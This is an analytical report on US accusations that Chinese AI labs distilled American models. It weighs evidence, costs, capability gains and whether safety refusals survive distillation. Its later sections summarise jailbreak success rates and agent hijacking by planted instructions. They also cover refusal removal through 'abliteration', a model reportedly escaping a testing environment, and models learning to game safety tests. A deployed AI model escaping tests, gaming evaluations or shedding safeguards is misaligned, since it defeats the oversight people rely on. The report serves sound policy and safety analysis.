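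Xian left out Fable's first release. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Three days later, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. The model returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Moonshot therefore had about 18 days in total to collect answers before K3's launch, and anything it collected in June would have been available for more than a month by then.

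Nobody could train a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, from scratch in that time, but a distiller can add new data in the last stages of training. The timing therefore rules out Fable as the basis of K3, but not as a source of some of its later training data. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot, or about 250,000 a day. If Moonshot had sent Fable requests at that rate for the three days in June, it would have had 750,000 exchanges. Assuming 40 exchanges per programming attempt and a 36% success rate, as for Alibaba earlier, that would give records of about 6,750 successful attempts, slightly more than *SWE-smith* got from Claude.

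Anthropic's September report is a bigger problem for Kratsios. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which includes the whole period when Moonshot could have used Fable before K3. Anthropic writes that only one of its cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It describes Z.AI as the company that targeted Fable, and says Z.AI gave up when the safeguards interfered. Anthropic describes only one sample of Moonshot's traffic, covering ten days, in which the vast majority of requests went to Opus.

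That doesn't disprove the claim about Fable. Anthropic calls its cases examples, so there may be others. It also says Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning from conversations "harvested through other means", so Moonshot might have got Fable's answers from a reseller. The government may also have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. Still, Anthropic had good reason to confirm a charge that the White House had made on its behalf, and its public evidence instead supports the charge that Moonshot distilled Opus.

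Other defenders of Moonshot pointed to K3's design. In *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) calls the accusation amateurish. Hu writes that Moonshot published a detailed technical report, and that new methods for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, made K3's training scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. He cites Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who called K3 an original architecture built from scratch, not a compressed imitation of another model.

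This is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot copied Fable's parameters, but Kratsios did not allege that. Distillation concerns the text a model trains on, not the architecture that processes it, so Moonshot could have invented everything Hsu admires and still trained K3 on Claude's answers.

Users also reported that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. This suggests that its training data included text written by Claude, but that text could have come from the open web or a public data set, and the name doesn't show whether Fable or Opus wrote it. Other companies' models, including Claude, have also misidentified themselves. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an analysis on LessWrong, judges K3 "somewhat distilled" and puts it about six months behind the best closed models. The author thinks K3 is closer to those models in its later training than in its initial training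 on large amounts of text. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of chips, because the initial training needs the most computing.

### Anthropic's seven laboratories

Anthropic published its September report on the 10th, two days after the advisory, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns to seven laboratories based in China and says it has "high confidence" in the attributions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the figures cover different periods, so daily averages make them easier to compare.

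| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Accused in the advisory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Yes |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Yes |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | No |
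| MiniMax | no figure | | | Yes |
| SenseTime | no figure | | | No |

DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was smaller. Anthropic may have chosen an unusually busy fortnight, however.

Anthropic's report supports the general accusation against five of the six companies the agencies name. The sixth, StepFun, is not among the seven companies the report covers. The report provides little evidence about the particular campaigns in the advisory. Its figures are all from 2026, while the agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025 and DeepSeek's to before mid-2025.

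The accusation against Z.AI is the one that most closely matches Anthropic's account. The agencies say Z.AI had distilled data from Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning. Anthropic describes a ten-day operation in June in which Z.AI used 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning from the same model, and sent 770,609 exchanges through a process that cleaned up the captured reasoning for training. But Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities, so the agencies may have repeated what it told them, which would make the match weaker evidence.

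Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also need explaining. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in a June letter that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, its count for May to July was above 151 million. If both figures are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day. This is possible, since Anthropic puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Alibaba would have had to stay fairly close to that peak for all eight weeks, including about five after the press reported the letter on 25 June. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened or whether it linked more accounts to Alibaba as it investigated, which would mean the June count was too low.

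The other providers have published less. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and OpenAI's February memo to Congress named DeepSeek. Google's disclosure of an attack on Gemini, which Lawfare cites, supports the claim that such extraction happens, but Google did not publicly name a company behind it. The agencies' claims about Grok include no figures from xAI. The public therefore has little evidence for the advisory's GPT, Gemini and Grok entries beyond the agencies' own statements.

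### Who benefits from the accusations

Anthropic sells models that compete with Kimi and Qwen, often at much higher prices, and it wants American policy to hinder its Chinese rivals. In the June letter, it told lawmakers that distillation turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) quotes one person who says American laboratories are worried, since their chief executives would hardly lobby against open-weight models that posed no threat. Tian Feng makes a harsher version of this argument in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by China's Global Times, where he accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect a monopoly. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which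 Anthropic accused less than three months later.

Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's large-model companies are politically stupid", 2026), a Chinese commentary, makes a more careful objection. Its author says Anthropic uses the single phrase "distillation attack" to cover breach of contract, fraud and the forwarding of users' data, in order to get American law changed. But the author also criticises the founders for ignoring the risks, and praises ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for banning distillation. That criticism makes little sense unless the author thinks other companies were distilling.

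Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the words "attack" and "espionage", and perhaps the choice of which companies to name, but a weaker reason to think that Anthropic invented the traffic. The September figures are embarrassing for a company that markets itself partly on security, because they show that Alibaba got more than 150 million answers from Claude after Anthropic had announced better defences. Anthropic also published details that fit poorly with the White House's claim about Fable, which a company making up evidence to please the government would probably have left out.

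## How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. This could mean that the models learned mostly from American outputs, which the numbers below make very unlikely. It could also mean that the models would have been much worse, or come out much later, without those outputs. That is hard to test, because nobody outside the companies can train Kimi or Qwen both with and without Claude's answers. But DeepSeek has published enough about V3 to check the agencies' claims about cost.

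### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies call the cost figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the GPU hours it used (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version made for the Chinese market.

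| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The hours are consistent with the other details DeepSeek gives. It says each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2,664,000. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would need about 54 days for that, which matches its statement that the initial training took less than two months.

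As DeepSeek warned, the total excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It also omits salaries and data purchases. Those experiments were probably expensive. The research group Epoch AI studied the computing budgets that MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed before their stock market listings, and found that final training runs used less than half of each company's research computing.

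V3's design and DeepSeek's engineering can explain the low cost of the final run without distillation. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Using all of them would take roughly 18 times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. Distilled answers could have reduced the cost only by letting DeepSeek train on less text, but it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, a large training set in 2024.

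### What the answers would have cost

The agencies don't say what the true cost of the data was. They do say that all six companies together extracted "billions of tokens", so suppose that DeepSeek alone bought ten billion output tokens at an illustrative price of $15 per million:

10,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $150,000

Adding this $150,000 to DeepSeek's figure of $5,576,000 gives $5,726,000, an increase of 2.7%. A buyer paying the usual transfer station price, about 14 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens, would have spent around $21,000. The prompts would add to the cost, but providers charge less for text they receive than for text they generate. DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion output tokens at full price to double its figure.

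Ten billion tokens is also less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that V3 trained on. If the agencies' complaint is about what the data cost to buy, that amount hardly changes the total cost.

The data could still be worth far more than it cost. In V3's own accounts, the stage that turned a predictor of web text into a useful assistant cost $10,000, less than 0.2% of the total, so spending is a poor guide to importance. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford compares a distiller to a restaurant owner who keeps ordering a rival's best dish to work out the recipe. The owner pays for the meals but not for the years the rival spent developing them. Similarly, one customer's API bill covers only a tiny part of what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on research.

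Nathan Lambert gives a second reason in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects response to Anthropic's February accusations. A Chinese company may have money for computing but be unable to buy enough chips, and an API lets it use somebody else's chips to produce its training data. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. For comparison, his team's fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion.

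The cost of equally good data from other sources gives one upper limit on the value of distilled data. American laboratories spend billions of dollars on companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts for the same work, and distil American models mainly because it is much cheaper and easier. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' answers.

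That limit has probably fallen. In late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, hardly any company published a strong model's full reasoning. Since R1 came out, anyone has been able to download a strong model that shows all its reasoning. American answers should now be most valuable where American models are still clearly ahead.

### The case for a large effect

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. Distillation may well explain part of this. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists three ways China has tried to overcome American chip restrictions: distillation, industrial espionage and efforts to obtain more computing power. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026)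 says it is now clear that Chinese efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure what a campaign adds to a model.

Cheung goes further and calls distillation "essential to the rise" of Chinese models, citing Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. The papers show that many researchers use and study the technique, but they can't show how much worse Kimi or Qwen would be without it.

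Epoch AI tried to estimate the effect. Some of its best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's older Qwen models. The training took about four billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at the price used above. The table shows the trained models' scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a larger set of competition problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

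| Model | Parameters active for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about ten points of its teacher on all three tests. Epoch AI calculates that reaching such scores without distillation would have taken several times as much initial training for GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. The large gap between these two estimates is a reason for caution, because a student that improves so much more on one test than another may have learned something narrow.

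Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a company's computing several times as effective, but probably not ten times. If the factor were three, a company with a tenth of Anthropic's computing would perform as if it had three tenths. That would be a very large benefit, but the company would still be well behind Anthropic. Epoch AI itself says the evidence is thin, since it combines studies of savings in data with studies of savings in model size.

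Distillation may save the most time when a company enters a new field. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert uses the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese company could collect physics problems, get a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on them, which would give it a starting point that its own model couldn't provide.

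The last argument for a large effect is that Chinese models resemble American ones. Kimi K3, for example, sometimes calls itself Claude. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, uses this kind of identity confusion as one measure of distillation. But resemblance is better evidence that a model learned from Claude's text than of how much it gained. A small set of carelessly filtered examples could teach a model the wrong name, while a much larger and more useful set would not if someone had removed the name first.

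### The case against "critical core"

A language model gets most of its knowledge of the world from its initial training, which the six companies appear to do themselves on a very large scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. A few billion tokens of distilled answers can't fill a model of that size with knowledge.

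DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it added no synthetic data to V3's initial training, but that some of the web pages V3 trained on contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. If that is true, some of what V3 learned from OpenAI's models came from the open web, which DeepSeek could collect without fraudulent accounts.

Beren's main argument is that reinforcement learning, which Beren credits with the big improvements in reasoning, has to reward the student model's own attempts. Claude's solution to a problem may include steps the student would never think of, and it leaves out the mistakes the student makes. Interconnects adds that generating the attempts takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning, so a distiller with access to Claude must still pay for most of that computing.

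Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model fails a problem in all of a thousand attempts, every attempt gets the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. If training on a few distilled solutions raises its success rate to 2%, it has 20 successful attempts to learn from. A small amount of data distilled from American models could therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

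Beren replies that a company can get the same start without a teacher. It would give its model many tries at easier problems, fine-tune it on the few successes and repeat. This takes more computing, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment shows that a model can learn to reason without a teacher. However, R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the examples DeepSeek then added for R1 came from several sources, including R1-Zero, and that the data for the next stage remains unknown.

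Beren also says that getting started is rarely the main difficulty, and that it is harder to build a wide variety of practice tasks and reliable ways to score them. This reply is less convincing, because distillers can get practice tasks from American models too, and Lambert says good prompts are often the hardest thing to get.

Collecting many good answers doesn't guarantee a better model. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. He also reports that the best teacher is often a surprising, smaller model rather than the strongest one. He considers the first fine-tuning on distilled data the start of a long process, and thinks distillation has become less important as companies have put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

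In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had run the campaign without most of the company knowing. Anthropic later counted more than 12 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many. DeepSeek's campaign no longer looks like a small experiment, although the July exchanges came after V4 and can't have helped train it.

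The published evidence suggests that distillation probably saved several of these companies a good deal of time and computing, especially in programming and other work with tools, which is a weaker claim than the agencies make. The evidence doesn't support one description for all six companies, since DeepSeek has published original methods that other laboratories now use, and Alibaba has its own money and data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than those inside big technology companies.

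### Are the copies as good as the originals?

In his April memorandum, NSTM-4, Kratsios wrote that models developed through such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Defense One (2026) reported. He said they could still perform comparably at lower cost on select benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*. Kratsios also said companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' reliability, Axios reported.

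There is some evidence that Chinese and other open-weight models look better on benchmarks than in use:

- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't see.
- AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on hacking. On narrow tasks it performed like a Claude model from February 2026, and on longer, more realistic exercises like one from November 2025.
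- On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, scaling01 found. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish.

Lambert agrees that closed models tend to be "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores (quoted in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*).

Distillation could cause this pattern. A model trained on Claude's answers to programming and mathematics problems gets good at such problems, which many benchmarks also contain. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. But the mini models, unlike K3, are small, and small models have less room for facts however they are trained.

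A company can also get inflated scores without distillation, by training its model on problems that resemble the tests. Lambert thinks Chinese companies approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look closer to the frontier than they are, because they need good scores to win attention in a crowded market. None of these comparisons separates the effect of this kind of training from the effect of distillation.

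A student model doesn't always end up behind its teacher, either. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. Kratsios's statement is probably true of most copies, but not all. A Chinese company could distill several American models, add its own reinforcement learning, and outperform any one of them at a particular task.

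### The gap in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent overall comparison. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

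The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so lags on the day of release are easier to compare. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. At release, K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind.

The gap is wider in hacking ability. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model and matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek put its V4 three to six months behind the frontier, in a technical report that Uren (2026) quotes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*. All these figures exclude unreleased American models, so Chinese models are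 probably further behind the best American ones than the figures indicate.

Distillation would produce a lag of a few months, because a distiller can't collect a model's answers before its release and then needs time to filter them and train on them. But a company that never distilled would also lag if it had fewer chips and spent its time reconstructing other companies' ideas from their papers. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A shortage of chips lengthens the lag, while distillation and good research shorten it, and the number of days measures only their combined effect.

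Uren writes that DeepSeek released V4 late because it had tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips. That delay isn't evidence of whose answers V4 learned from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, about the same as K3.1 Pro, although Meta is American and had plenty of chips. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, but its model Ergo was still 175 days behind.

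A more informative test would be how Chinese companies' models perform after the companies lose access to American models. If their next models fell much further behind while their supply of chips stayed the same, that would be good evidence that they had depended on distillation. K3.1 Pro came out eight weeks after the advisory and was closer to the frontier than K3 had been, but Moonshot could have collected the training data before anyone cut off its access. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models would also make later results hard to interpret, because it would still be distilling American models.

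## Do distilled models lose their safety protections?

In its February post, Anthropic made a security argument as well as a commercial one. American companies build systems to stop people from using their models to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks, and Anthropic said an illicitly distilled model was "unlikely to retain" those protections. A Chinese laboratory could then put the unprotected abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. If it released the model openly, the abilities would spread beyond any government's control.

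Kratsios went further in NSTM-4, the White House memorandum of April. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes him as writing that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. He accuses someone of removing the safeguards, while Anthropic's claim requires only that they get lost in copying. Neither Kratsios nor Anthropic offered a test, but researchers have since run several experiments on accidental loss.

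### Which safeguards a student model can learn

A provider protects its model in three ways. In the later stages of training, it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs separate filters that check requests and answers, and it monitors accounts so that it can ban customers who keep making harmful requests.

Only the refusals can enter a student's training data, because they are text that the teacher writes. If Claude declines to write a scam email and a distiller trains on that exchange, the student becomes more likely to decline similar requests. The filters and the monitoring run on the provider's computers, so a distiller that wants them has to build its own. Z.AI says it screens risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitors the model's work, and has trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen.

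A student model learns refusals from its teacher model only if the distiller asks the teacher harmful questions and keeps the refusals as training data. Someone collecting solutions to programming problems has no reason to do either, and the tests used to filter out bad solutions would also remove any refusals.

A distiller can also copy refusals on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model altered to refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The student model learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. Training on the censor-friendly answers that DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude would work in much the same way.

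The provider's filters can't fully contain dangerous abilities either, because harmless answers can improve a student model in a dangerous field. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on harmless answers from safeguarded models closed about 40% of the gap with an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, but the result is a problem for any provider that relies on filters.

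### Do refusals survive distillation?

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared how well knowledge and refusals pass to a student model. They trained teacher models to refuse almost every request that contained a hidden trigger, then trained students on the teachers' output for other requests. Students that saw only the teachers' text refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 19% to 85.5%, depending on the model.

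When the teacher models had been trained on difficult science questions, the student models' average score on such questions rose from 26% to 31%, whether they learned from text or from probabilities.

This result supports Anthropic's argument, because a customer of a closed API gets only text. The answers a teacher model writes when it isn't refusing contain little information about when it would refuse. But the models were small, with four billion parameters or fewer, and a planted trigger is more artificial than a refusal to help with a weapon.

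Distillation can also make the student refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before. For *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron, a medical model, for about $12. Llama gave unsafe answers to 46% of harmful prompts before this training and 86% after it. Meditron gave unsafe answers to 66%, so it was not a well-protected teacher. The test set was also small, with only 50 hand-written prompts.

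In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used teacher and student models that had all received safety training. They distilled three small models on harmless instructions and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. They also fine-tuned the same models on the data set's reference answers, without a teacher.

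| Student | Test of harmful requests | Before training | After fine-tuning without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
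| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Compliance rose in all six rows, but distillation raised it more than ordinary fine-tuning did in only three. Much of the loss of safety protections therefore seems to come from further training of any kind on data that contains no refusals.

The format of the data also mattered. These figures come from training with the usual chat format, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. When Budathoki and colleagues left the markers out, distillation raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure to only 19.2%, and Qwen's HarmBench figure barely changed. A distilled model could therefore keep or lose much of its caution because of a formatting choice unrelated to the teacher.

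"Safety" also covers several behaviours, which don't all change in the same direction. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a student of a reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-following model. On harmless prompts, the student produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the ordinary model. It also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary model refused almost none. But under one kind of attack, the student leaked private information in 50% of cases, against 97% for the ordinary model.

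### Traits in seemingly unrelated data

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through text that doesn't mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which researchers told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes gave replies, such as "Purrfect!", that expressed a fondness for cats too.

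According to Mansurov and colleagues, this works only if the teacher and student were developed from the same base model. A likely reason is that the obsession slightly changes how often the teacher produces certain numbers. A student with nearly the same parameters can most easily match this pattern by changing in the same way, so it picks up the obsession too. A model with different parameters would match the pattern through some other change. The effect may be narrower still, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

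Moonshot and Alibaba train their own base models, so under this condition Kimi and Qwen could not pick up Claude's hidden traits from lists of numbers. Ordinary answers may pass on more of a model's traits than numbers do. For *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of human harm to reach a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained student models on those answers, then gave the students workplace decisions in which the profitable choice could hurt someone.

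IBM's Granite, a model from a different family, avoided the harmful choice 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the other teacher. For an older Qwen model, the figures were 59% and 31%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, Granite showed hardly any difference, so the effect isn't dependable.

Much of the influence came from the about 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These tokens were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training shrank the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't shrink it.

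Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on refusals, but their two teacher models refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate, so there was little difference to pass on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model distilled from Claude would inherit Claude's refusals. It does suggest that a student model could pick up some of its teacher's caution or recklessness from answers about science.

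### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has tested several of the accused companies' models. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions attackers had planted in their work, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

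Independent testers found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every harmful request made directly, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. A jailbreak published for the previous model still worked without changes.

A later Just Security article calling for restrictions on Chinese AI describes Chinese models' safeguards as "consistently weak". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, and the best public jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent. However, it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology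 questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't refuse to develop exploits or attack networks either. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. The best American models, with their filters switched off, succeeded in six or seven. An American security firm said K3 had also broken out of a British government testing environment, although The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes similar incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

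Tests may increasingly make models look safer than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would if a real criminal were using it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models rarely recognised that they were being tested until a few months earlier, but now do so almost as often as American ones.

### Other explanations for weak safeguards

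None of these results shows that distillation weakened the models' protections. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the American models' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloaded them might. This is a sensible way to measure what such a person could do, but some of the difference comes from the filters, which distillation can't copy. The Chinese companies' online services might also give different results.

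The Chinese companies may also do less safety work. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, including all six in the advisory. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a developer that gives safety a low priority would probably build models with weak refusals whether or not it trained them on Claude's answers.

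A company can also repair some of the damage after distilling. Tang and Yen trained their students further to prefer safer answers. This made all of them more cautious, although the reckless teacher's student was still less cautious than the others. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay suggests that the company doesn't want its models stripped of protection, at least against hacking.

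As with capability, only the companies could isolate the effect of distillation. They could train one version of a model with answers from American models and one without, give both the same safety training, and compare their refusals.

### Open release and military use

Even if Kimi K3 had inherited all of Claude's refusals, anyone with enough skill could download it and remove them. CAISI says that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong, for instance by "abliteration", which removes its tendency to refuse. The same is true of OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b and Meta's Muse Glimmer. Refusals are still worth having because they hinder people who use a hosted version or don't know how to alter a model, but they can't contain a dangerous ability once the model's weights are public.

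A narrower security argument is still serious. If distillation helps Chinese companies release capable hacking models several months earlier, defenders have less time to fix the flaws those models can find. This harm depends on how much ability distillation adds, and it would arise even if the student model copied the teacher's refusals perfectly.

The military argument depends even less on refusals, since an army that has a model's parameters can retrain it to do what the army wants. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts, documented by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also quotes American officials who say DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. In January 2025, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Z.AI for helping to modernise China's military.

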